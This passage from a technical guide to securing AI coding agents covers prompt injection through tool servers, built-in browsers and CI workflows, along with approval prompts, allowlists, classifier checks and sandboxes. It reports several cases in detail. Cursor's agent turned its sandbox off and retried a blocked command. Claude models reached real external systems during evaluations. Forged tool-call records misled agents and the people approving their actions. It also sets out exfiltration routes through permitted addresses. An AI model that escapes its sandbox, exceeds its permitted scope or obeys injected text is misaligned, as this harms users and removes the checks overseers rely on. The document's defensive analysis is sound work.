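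Pillar had reported the flaw privately at the end of August. About a month later, according to Poireault, OpenCode's maker Anomaly confirmed receipt but said malicious tool servers were "outside their threat model". It released the fix without a CVE number or an advisory. Pillar objected that scanners and dependency alerts would therefore miss vulnerable copies, and that companies might never learn they needed to upgrade.

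Anomaly is right that nobody can make a malicious tool server safe to use, since it can always return false results or mislead the model. But a user who connects to a remote server agrees only to exchange messages with it, and has no reason to expect it to start programs on their laptop. The command also ran during login, before the user had asked the server to do anything. Whatever Anomaly thinks of the threat, Pillar is right about the advisory, because Anomaly had already fixed the flaw and users needed to know which version to install.

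A separate OpenCode flaw, described by rucnyz, let a malicious server run shell commands on the user's machine through a login attempt. After the attempt, the browser returns to a page that OpenCode serves locally. This page displayed the server's error message without removing any code from it, so the server could send JavaScript as the error. OpenCode's local interface accepted requests from any localhost page, so the script could use it to open a session and run the commands. Checking the `Origin` header helps little if the permitted origins include everything on localhost.

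### Browsers built into coding tools

Many coding tools now contain a browser so the agent can preview a web application or read documentation. Ordinary browsers prevent a web page from running commands on the computer, stop a local file from reading the user's other files, and control what appears in the address bar. On 29 October, Forever Security published attacks on five tools whose built-in browsers had relaxed one of these rules, a pattern it named EMBRACE.

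The attack on Cursor was the only one of the five that ran code. Cursor's browser let every web page put content directly into the agent's message box. The researchers' page showed a button labelled "Start setup" with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer only had to press Enter. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, but the agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Zorz reports that the attack depended on which model was used. An agent that can leave its sandbox after a failure is effectively unconfined, unless a person refuses the second attempt.

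In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a local web page could read files across the disk and send them to an attacker. Researchers disguised a project as a financial report and asked the assistant to set it up according to the README. The assistant offered a link to an HTML file in the project, and one click started the attack. Codex didn't restrict the page's access to files. VS Code and Claude Desktop limited the page to the project folder, but not the web workers (background scripts) it could start. On the researchers' own machine, the attack collected SSH keys, `.env` files and access tokens. The attack only steals files, but an attacker can often use the stolen keys to run code elsewhere.

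KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) compared the report with the vendors' statements and release notes:

| Tool | What the attacker could do | Position on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Run a program after one press of Enter | Fixed on 1 October; no advisory or version number |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address, such as GitHub's login page | Fixed in 1.1.29 on 13 October |
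| OpenAI Codex | Read any file after one click | Not fixed as of 0.166.0; OpenAI said it was working on a solution |
| VS Code | Read any file after one click | Not fixed as of 1.144.0; Microsoft rejected the report |
| Claude Desktop | Read any file after one click | Unclear; Anthropic accepted another company's report of the flaw |

Microsoft rejected the VS Code report because Workspace Trust is supposed to guard that boundary. Anthropic gave the same reason for declining Forever's report on Claude Desktop, but it accepted Noma Security's matching report, filed a day later, as valid. This reasoning holds only if a person who trusts a project to run in an editor has also agreed to let a page in it read their SSH keys. VS Code and Claude Desktop both limited the page to the project folder, which suggests that their developers meant these to be separate permissions.

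Forever sells software that monitors AI agents, so it benefits from the attention, but KIberblick found the technical details well documented. Until the vendors confirm fixes, users of Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop should open unfamiliar local pages and log in to websites in an ordinary browser, which restricts pages much more. Copilot's false address also reached the agent, so asking the agent whether a page was genuine would not have exposed the trick.

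### Why build systems are harder to protect

Build systems, such as the widely used GitHub Actions, run scripts automatically when somebody changes a project or proposes a change, usually to test the code and publish new versions. Some projects now run agents in these systems to sort bug reports or review proposed changes.

Jha and colleagues divide coding agents into six levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5. At level 3, the agent runs commands while a person supervises the session. At level 4, the person sees only the finished result. An agent in a build system often works at level 4, so nobody is there to notice a strange command or refuse it. On a public project, any stranger can give the agent text to read by opening an issue. The build system also often holds secrets, such as the tokens for publishing new versions.

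Researchers have repeatedly found these conditions together. CyberScoop reported that the security company Aikido found that coding tools from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others regularly bring untrusted text into development workflows. ThreatCluster's *AI Vendors Downplay Security Flaws in Popular Tools* summarises other research showing that attackers could take over three agents used with GitHub Actions and steal their keys: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot. None of the vendors issued a CVE number or a public advisory.

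Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers used an AI agent to sort new GitHub issues. Their workflow put each issue's title in the model's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a crafted title could make the agent run an attacker's code. The sorting job had no publishing tokens, but it shared a cache (a store of files that speeds up later jobs) with the job that released new versions. An attacker could plant files in the cache, wait for the release job to use them, and steal that job's tokens.

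Cline removed the workflow and tried to revoke the exposed tokens, but one still worked. On 17 February somebody used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. That version was available for about eight hours, and installing it also installed the OpenClaw agent. OpenClaw itself isn't malware, but the attacker could have used the same access to install anything.

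A safer job for sorting bug reports would give the model no shell, no secrets and no cache shared with other jobs. The model would return one label from a fixed list, and ordinary code in a second job would check the label and apply it. An attacker could then do little more than get a report mislabeled. However, such an agent can't reproduce a bug or write a fix. If the project wants an agent to do that, the agent should work in an isolated job without secrets, and a person should review its proposed change before any job with secrets runs it.

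Changes proposed by outsiders can also include new project settings for the agent, and nobody is there to answer a trust prompt in a build job. The job should take the agent's settings only from the branch that the project's maintainers have reviewed.

### Handling an unknown repository

1. Read the configuration before opening the folder with an agent or a code editor. The repository's web page or a plain text viewer is enough. The table below lists the main places to look.

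| File or folder | What to look for |
|---|---|
| `.claude/` | Hooks, tool servers approved in advance, or a changed address for model requests |
| `.mcp.json` | Every command, with its arguments |
| `.vscode/` | Tasks that run when the folder opens, and settings that approve tool calls |
| `AGENTS.md`, rule files and the README | Instructions unrelated to the project, hidden characters, and setup steps that download something |
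| Package files, such as `package.json` | Scripts that run during installation |
| HTML files | Scripts that load other local files or start web workers |

2. Start the agent in the same kind of disposable environment as an unknown notebook, and leave out the browser profile too. Unlike a notebook, the agent usually needs one secret, its own model key. That key should be a separate one with a low spending limit, and it shouldn't give access to files that colleagues share.

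3. Answer the trust prompt only inside that environment. Refusing would leave the agent of little use, but accepting is much less dangerous when there is almost nothing to steal.

4. Ask the agent to explain the project before it installs or runs anything, and keep approvals on. The person approving should read the whole command, including the arguments. If a command fails inside the sandbox and the agent asks to repeat it outside, the answer should be no until someone knows why it failed.

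5. Check the settings again after the session. Git can list the files that have changed, although it leaves out any that the project tells it to ignore. A new hook, tool server or approval setting that nobody requested is a good reason to delete the environment and start again.

6. Add credentials one at a time, when a task requires them, and remove them afterwards. For example, the analyst could test the repair script on invented orders and then give it a copy of the damaged file, without ever connecting it to the order database.

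7. Repeat the first step whenever the project updates. Comparing the new configuration files with the old ones takes much less time than reading them all again.

Reading the files will catch a plain hook or an odd tool server, but it is a poor way to find a well-disguised instruction among thousands of lines. The clean environment therefore matters more, and a developer with little time should set it up first. If a project can't run without a company database or a paid service, a test account with invented data keeps the precautions useful, though somebody has to create and maintain it.

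## Deciding which actions an agent may take

Starting an agent in a clean environment limits what it can damage, but someone still has to decide what it may do with the access it keeps. Action authorisation is the decision, before an action runs, whether this agent may take it with these arguments for this user. Suppose the analyst asks the agent to email last night's failed orders to a colleague in finance. Six pieces of information bear on the decision:

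| Input | In this example |
|---|---|
| User | The analyst, who may see sales orders but not salaries |
| Agent | The order-analysis agent, which has no reason to touch other systems |
| Tool | The one that sends email |
| Arguments | The recipient, the message and the attached file |
| Origin of the data | The analyst typed the recipient's name; the orders came from the database |
| Current task | Reporting on the failed import |

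A check that ignores one of these inputs can't distinguish some attacks from legitimate work. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated bank. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, which requires changing standing order 7. In the same notice, an attacker has written an instruction to change standing order 6, a music subscription, so that it pays the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a check that looks only at the tool's name must allow both or refuse both.

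### Outside the model and within the user's rights

The software around the model should decide which actions an agent may take, because injected text can influence the model but can't change the software's rules. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent system built on this separation, but doesn't claim that it makes an agent safe.

Many developers still put security rules in instructions that only the model reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined such rules in CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions for Claude Code. An automated classifier found a matching built-in control for 16.6% of them, but human reviewers found only about 35% of those matches correct. A rule such as "Never commit secrets" is hard to enforce with a command pattern because it depends on what is in the files.

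An agent also shouldn't be able to do anything that its user can't. Companies often give a shared agent one powerful account, because that takes less work than checking each person's rights. A trainee who isn't allowed to see salary data could then get it by asking the agent. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

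The remedy is to allow an action only if both the user and the agent have the right to take it. The tool can look up the user's rights itself. The agent's rights should follow the principle of least privilege, covering only what its task requires, so that an attacker who misleads the agent gains less.

Least privilege also helps against mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. An administrator might well have the right to grant that role, but the task required much less access.

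### Asking a person

The simplest check is to ask the user before each action. Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August 2026 figures. Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that gives better evidence. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and partway through each session one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with an automatic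 check. Real developers may refuse more often, but the rate would have to be far higher for approval to be a dependable defense.

Developers may not have time to review each approval prompt carefully. Anthropic says they face "dozens or hundreds" of these decisions a day. A developer who gets 200 prompts a day and spends 20 minutes on them has six seconds for each, which is enough to recognise a routine command but not to work out what a long one would delete. At 30 seconds each, the developer could review only 40 in that time, so something else would have to decide the other 160.

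Suppose also that one of the 200 prompts is an attack, equally likely to come at any point in a single long session. At the testers' rates of 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the rest, the developer would have about an 8% chance of stopping it.

Reading approval prompts more carefully doesn't help if the prompts are misleading. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack that worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The attacker proposes a malicious change to a project and includes a forged record of a tool call in the change's description. The record appears to show the agent reading harmless code. The agent treats the record as real, judges the change safe and asks the user for permission to merge it. The user sees an ordinary merge command and an explanation based on code that isn't in the change.

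A good permission prompt therefore shows facts the software gathered itself, such as the lines that would change or the address that would receive a file. Asking users to approve larger steps also helps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they may often reject plans for being unhelpful rather than unsafe.

### Allowlists, and how Cursor's failed

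A command allowlist lets an agent run listed commands without asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allowlist rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of these rules permit Python or another interpreter with any arguments, which is practically the same as permitting everything.

Cursor had a less obvious gap, CVE-2026-22708. Its agent could run certain shell built-ins without approval even if they weren't on the user's allowlist. Built-ins are commands that the shell carries out itself instead of starting another program. Some of them set environment variables. This changes no files, but many programs use these variables to decide which helper program to start or where to load code from. Injected text could make the agent change a variable so that a trusted command would later run the attacker's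 code.

*Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)*, by danusminimus, who found the flaw, reports that the attack worked even with an empty allowlist. In one form of the attack, the user approved an ordinary command, such as `git branch`, that the altered variables had made dangerous. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) lists Cursor 2.3 as the first fixed version, and a January assessment in the same record lists no known exploitation.

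An allowlist matches the text of a command, but what the command does also depends on the environment variables, the current folder and the files it reads. For example, `python3 report.py` runs whatever `report.py` contains, and the agent may have just rewritten it.

Even a command that the user requested can have effects that nobody expected. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two such commands that Claude Code's automatic check allowed. One ran a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment, and the other ran a database update that also dropped three tables. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and giving the approver a short report of what changed. This added about half a second to each allowed command. The report can't show effects on outside systems that the sandbox doesn't reproduce, and a malicious program might hide its harmful behavior until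 the real run, as one of the plugin updates written by Kan and colleagues did.

Allowlists remain useful for a few complete commands with fixed arguments, but they should not include interpreters. The software should treat shell built-ins like any other command and start each command with a fresh set of environment variables.

### Written policies over tools and arguments

A written policy can limit which arguments an agent passes to a tool as well as which tools it may call, for example by letting the banking agent change standing order 7 but no other. To measure how much this helps, Sharma and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. They counted an attack as admitted if the defense would allow every tool call the attack needed. A list of permitted tool names admitted 99 of 609 attacks, while a policy that also fixed the exact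 arguments admitted one.

That exact policy came from the benchmark's answer key, which no company has for its daily work. Progent and AC4A, two research systems, instead have a model write a policy for each task. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies for the rent example, both systems accepted the correct new amount, 1,200, but also accepted zero, one cent and a badly formatted 12,000.

Vague requests are harder still. "Do everything on my to-do list" lets the list determine the actions, whereas "pay this bill" at least names one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on an undefended agent succeeded far more often when the request left the action open. With GPT-4o-mini, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of those cases, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified everything.

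Progent kept attack rates low for all types of request in AgentDojo and reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. But on a second set of more open-ended tasks, such as shopping and managing code repositories, the same model completed about 7% of tasks with Progent and 47% without it. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and a newer one would probably write better policies. Even so, a written policy suits an agent with a narrow, repeated job, because a person can write the rules once and correct them when legitimate requests fail.

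### A second model as the approver

Claude Code's auto mode gives most approval decisions to a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. By 12 November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It works as follows:

1. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without the classifier.
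2. For other actions, such as shell commands, the classifier first makes a quick decision and leans towards blocking.
3. If that first stage objects, the classifier reasons about the action before making the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

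In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier that checks an agent's actions receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results of those calls, where injected text would usually be, and the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve something dangerous. Auto mode also ignores a user's broad allow rules, because they would let the agent run commands such as arbitrary Python without the check.

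Anthropic has published these error rates:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% missed |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% missed |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | 12% missed, then 7% after improvements |

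The first three results are the oldest, and the last two are from August. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a loosely related instruction as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project) hasn't agreed to have its history overwritten.

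Auto mode blocked 937 of the testers' dangerous commands, including all but six of the 143 that people refused. Routinely prompting a tester to review every command as well would therefore have added very little, raising the total only to 943.

Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average when the same models ran without permission checks, so the result is better evidence that the models resist injection than that the classifier blocks it.

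An independent test produced much worse figures. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code ordinary maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. When the agents tried to change something outside the permitted scope, their permission checkers approved 54% of attempts in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate actions.

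The test was hard because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or its checker. No checker could have known whose files to delete, though a careful colleague might have asked.

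The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, such as the owner and the part of the system. On the same recorded actions, the checkers' miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20% to 26% for Codex, and they also blocked less legitimate work. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so real users would write less complete ones. Still, stating the scope takes only one line and helped far more than a stronger checking model, which brought no improvement in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, the stronger model missed fewer actions only because it refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the software treats as a block.

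Hiding tool results from the classifier can also make it miss out-of-scope actions. For example, it can't tell who owns job 123 from a command to cancel it. In a common test procedure, checkers that were given the scope missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. But showing the results would expose the classifier to injected text. The software could avoid this by looking up the owner itself and passing on only that field, provided an attacker can't edit it.

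A checker can also detect a problem and approve the action anyway. Codex rated how well the user had authorised each action and how risky it was. It approved 16 of the 30 actions it rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk. A rule that blocks every poorly authorised action, whatever its risk, would prevent these approvals.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a research system with code released by Google, tries to prevent injected text from choosing actions at all. Suppose the analyst asks for the failed-order report to go to the contact named in the log. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains the design, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

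1. A planning model reads only the analyst's request and writes a short program that reads the log, finds the contact's address and sends the report.
2. An interpreter runs this program and calls the tools.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts the address from the log. If the log contains malicious instructions, this model may return a wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program.
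4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

A strict policy would block the action because the address came from text that an outsider could have written. This stops an attacker who planted the address, but it also stops the analyst if the address is genuine.

The study of forged data measured both effects using GPT-5.2. Without an added defense, the agent completed 86.5% of its tasks, and 49.1% of the attacks succeeded. With Progent, the agent completed 81.4% of its tasks, and 22.2% of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL's strictest setting stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks. In CaMeL's normal setting, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded because a bug removed the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. The researchers reported the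 bug to CaMeL's developers.

CaMeL also takes some work to set up. The planning model writes its program before seeing any results, so it needs a description of the format each tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the standard tool descriptions left this out, so the researchers had to add it. They consider this a modest task that a developer does once for each set of tools.

A newer system, ROPE, applies the restriction only to sensitive arguments, which it accepts if their values trace back to the user. GPT-4o-mini completed 43% of the open-ended tasks with ROPE, compared with 47% without a defense, and attackers who adapted to ROPE succeeded 2.9% of the time. That is a far better balance between task completion and security than Progent's, but Ma led both the development of ROPE and this evaluation, so ROPE needs an independent test.

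### Security and finished work together

Sharma and colleagues compared five defenses on AgentDojo. They gave each defense thousands of tool calls that the tasks didn't need and measured the share it would have allowed ("excess access" in the table), giving more weight to calls that could do more harm. All five defenses used Claude Sonnet 5 to make their decisions or write their policies.

| Defense | Method | Excess access | Attacks admitted | Tasks completed without and with it |
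|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Written policy | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | Written policy | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Permission Assistant | A model judges each call | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | A model judges each call | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |
| CaMeL | Data tracking | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |

An admitted attack would still have failed if the agent had ignored the injected text, so these aren't success rates. Auto mode clearly allowed more excess access than the other four defenses, which differ too little to rank. This is partly by design, since auto mode aims to block destructive or unauthorised actions and allows many harmless ones that a task doesn't strictly need. The researchers also had to measure auto mode indirectly, by instructing the agent to propose each call.

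Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of access open, but agents' task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher with Progent. Buyers can't tell from a security score alone whether a product is precise or simply refuses a lot, so they should ask for both the security score and the completion rate on tasks like their own.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a rule of thumb for designing agents, which it called the Agents Rule of Two. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session:

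- It processes input that an outsider could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without a person's approval or some other reliable check. The rule is popular because a team can apply it in a meeting, before anyone has written a policy. The order-analysis agent reads customers' delivery notes and private order data, so under this rule it shouldn't also send email on its own.

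The rule is too strict for an agent that has all three properties in a harmless combination. If the only change the order-analysis agent could make were saving its summary to one fixed internal folder, it would still count as changing something, but an attacker could do little with that. Limiting one tool's arguments can remove most of the danger while keeping the tool available.

The rule is too loose for an agent that reads web pages and can delete files. If none of the files are private, the agent has only two of the properties, but injected text could still make it destroy a week's work. With a shell, it might also find credentials that its designers didn't know were on the machine, which would give it the missing property. An agent with private data and powerful tools but no outside input can still make a serious mistake, though the rule wasn't meant to cover that risk.

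Teams can also misjudge whether input is trustworthy. For example, a company may trust its own database even though customers write the delivery notes stored there. Text saved in one session may enter a later one, so counting each session's properties separately can miss an attack. The rule also often falls back on human approval, which works only if the prompts are rare enough for people to read. The rule is useful for a first check of a design, but it doesn't determine which individual actions to allow.

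### A policy for the order-analysis agent

The analyst's company could start with this short policy, which applies when a member of the sales team is using the agent. Software outside the model enforces the policy by applying the first row that matches each action.

| Tool | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `read_orders` | The user may see these rows, and the task needs them | Allow |
| `run_python` | The code runs in a sandbox with a copy of those rows, no network and no credentials | Allow |
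| `send_report` | The user named the recipient, who is in the company directory | Ask the user |
| Everything else, including changes to this policy | None | Refuse |

To apply the first row, the software needs to know what the task requires. The analyst could choose a task such as "failed imports" from a menu when starting the session, and the company would decide beforehand which tables and dates that task covers.

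The analyst asks how many orders failed last night in each country. The model generates a `read_orders` call for last night's orders, with the country and status columns. The software confirms that the analyst may see these rows and that they belong to the task, so it allows the call to run without an approval prompt.

A delivery note contains an instruction for AI systems to send the customer list to an outside address for "verification". The model follows it and requests `send_report` with that address. The software refuses because the analyst never named this recipient and the recipient isn't in the directory. It doesn't ask the analyst for approval, because a tired analyst might give it. It records the attempt so that somebody can look for the planted note.

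The analyst asks the agent to send the finished report to Priya in finance. Priya's name is in the analyst's message and in the directory, but the report contains customers' details, so the software shows the analyst Priya's full address, the file's name, the number of customers in it and the columns it includes before sending it. The software takes this information from the directory and the file, not the model. The analyst notices that the file includes phone numbers, which finance doesn't need, and asks for a version without them.

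Under this policy, the analyst can't send a report to a supplier through the agent, even for a good reason, and has to do it by hand. If this happens often, the company can add a short list of approved suppliers. The software also has to keep the analyst's typed words separate from pasted text, because a pasted email could name a recipient too.

The policy also does not ensure that the report is correct. A forged record in a delivery note could mislead the model, so ordinary code should calculate the totals from the database's own columns. The row for `run_python` sets no conditions on the code itself, because the code's text is a poor guide to what it will do. The safety of allowing it to run therefore depends on the sandbox.

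## Confining code that has been allowed to run

The company's policy lets the order-analysis agent run any Python code, but only in a sandbox, an enforced boundary on what the code can reach. Confinement limits the damage when an action should not have been allowed. A sandbox applies the same limits whether the harmful code came from an attacker, a mistaken model or the user.

Harmful instructions can reach an agent through its own user. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a company researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code and asked the employee to run it. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company's model-based defenses look for actions the user didn't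 ask for, but these instructions came from the user. A sandbox that hid the credentials file or blocked the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft.

### Files, network, processes and credentials

A sandbox has to limit four things:

- the files that code can read, and those it can change
- the network addresses it can contact, including internal ones
- the processes it can start or interfere with, and the time and memory they can use
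- the credentials it can use, such as keys, tokens and logged-in accounts

If the sandbox confines the agent's code to one folder of orders but leaves the network open, malicious code can send every order to a stranger. It can also contact services inside the company's network, including the address where cloud machines get their credentials, and use those credentials to reach data outside the folder.

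If the sandbox blocks the network but lets code read and change the analyst's files, the code can read the analyst's SSH keys but can't send them directly. It can, however, add a line to the shell's startup file. When the analyst next opens a terminal, that line runs outside the sandbox, where it can use the network to send the keys. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* gives much the same reasons for limiting both file and network access.

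Code can get around limits on files and network connections by using other processes or stolen credentials. If it can control a program outside the sandbox, it can make that program open a blocked file or connection. A stolen credential works from any machine that can reach the service, and it can let the code access somebody's data through a permitted connection that would otherwise be harmless.

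### What a permitted address lets code do

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only listed addresses. The list had to include Anthropic's own service, because Cowork can't work without it. An outside report showed how an attacker could use this to steal files. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that checked outgoing traffic allowed the upload because it went to a permitted address.

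Putting an address on the allowlist therefore permits everything that anyone can do there. Code-hosting sites, cloud storage and many chat services all accept uploads, so even a short list can still be permissive. Anthropic's fix was to add a second proxy that reads requests to its service and passes only those with the session token issued to that virtual machine, so the attacker's key no longer works from inside it.

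A proxy can also keep the valuable credential out of the sandbox. In the web version of Claude Code, the sandbox holds only a limited credential for a Git proxy. When the agent pushes code, the proxy checks this credential and the destination branch, then attaches the real GitHub token. Malicious code in the sandbox therefore can't steal the token, but it can still push bad code to the permitted branch, so someone has to review that branch before merging it.

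A sandbox may also lack the network limits it is supposed to have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. An administrator should test from inside the sandbox that connections fail, rather than rely on a description of the environment.

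### Five kinds of boundary

Programs use system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel, to open files, make network connections and start other programs. The main types of sandbox differ in how they handle these calls.

A restricted interpreter blocks parts of the programming language, so it acts before the code makes any system call. An operating-system sandbox uses the kernel to block certain system calls from a program and anything it starts. Claude Code uses Seatbelt for this on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. A container gives code its own view of files, processes and the network, but the host's kernel still handles its system calls.

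A user-space kernel such as gVisor is an ordinary program that handles most system calls itself, so the code has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. A small virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, isolates the virtual machine from the host.

| Boundary | What the code still shares with the host | Main cost | Documented failure, 2025 or 2026 |
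|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | The application's process, memory and account | Many language features and libraries stop working | Semantic Kernel's filter missed dangerous names (CVE-2026-26030) |
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, and often files it can read | Little delay, but some tools need exceptions | Cursor's agent turned its sandbox off and retried a blocked command |
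| Container | The kernel, and the software that sets up containers | Somebody has to build and update images | NVIDIA's toolkit let a container take over the host (CVE-2025-23266) |
| User-space kernel | The host's kernel, through far fewer calls | Slower system calls, and some programs don't run | None in gVisor itself, in Anthropic's account |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware | Startup time, memory and less visibility | Cowork's proxy let files out through a permitted address |

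Anthropic reports that its hypervisors also held, so the last row describes a failure around the virtual machine. Such accounts cover only what a company noticed and chose to publish, and there is little independent research to compare them with. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Only three of them (3.5%) dealt with the security of code execution, while 66% dealt with attacks on what a model reads, such as prompt injection.

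Virtual machines have drawbacks besides startup time. Cowork's whole agent originally ran inside one, so when the machine failed to start, the user couldn't ask the agent what was wrong. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out and left only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the user's computer. Those servers now run like any other installed software, so the virtual machine doesn't confine them.

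Cowork's virtual machine also hides activity from security teams, because the monitoring software on a company laptop registers it as a single process and can't inspect what happens inside. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this isn't the same as live monitoring.

A restricted interpreter can suit short expressions, such as search filters, but not data analysis, which needs Python's libraries. An operating-system sandbox suits a developer who has to work with the tools already on their laptop. gVisor or a virtual machine is worth the extra overhead when code that nobody has read runs on a server that holds other people's data.

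### GPU access and the NVIDIA toolkit

Code that trains or runs AI models often needs a graphics processor (GPU), which a container can't access by default. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects the container to the GPU and its drivers on the host by running a helper program, called a hook, while the container is being created. The hook runs on the host with high privileges.

In CVE-2025-23266, the hook inherited environment variables chosen by whoever built the container image. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a failure to restrict these variables before starting the hook. A malicious image could set a variable that made the hook load the attacker's code, much as in Cursor's allowlist flaw, and the code then ran on the host as root.

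The security company Wiz found the flaw and reported it in May 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* warns that the danger is greatest in cloud services that run different customers' containers on the same GPU machines, where one customer could take the others' data and models. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8 in July.

Wiz calls the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates it one step lower, as "Important", because an attacker must already be able to run code in a container. The lower rating makes sense for a server that runs only the company's own software, but a sandbox for untrusted code gives attackers this ability.

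The risk here depends mostly on who supplies the container image. If the company builds it and the model writes only a script to run inside, an attacker has no easy way to set the image's variables. If a coding agent can build and start containers on a GPU machine, an attacker could use a planted instruction to supply the whole image. Wiz recommends never relying on containers alone and adding at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

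Version 1.17.8 is no longer enough. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), published on 1 July, describes another flaw in the toolkit, with a severity of 8.5. An attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, the flaw affects versions through 1.19.0 and is fixed in 1.19.1. Red Hat offers no workaround, so GPU hosts need the update. Hosts that only count failed orders don't need a GPU, and leaving the toolkit off them avoids both flaws.

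### How a download function defeated a remote sandbox

Semantic Kernel includes a plugin that runs the model's Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. The sandbox has its own files and no access to the host, the machine where the agent runs. Two helper functions on the host move files in and out of the sandbox, so a program can, for example, collect a finished chart.

In the .NET version, the developers had accidentally marked the download function as a tool the model could call (CVE-2026-25592). The model could therefore choose where on the host to save a file, and the function didn't check the location. Microsoft describes an attack in these steps:

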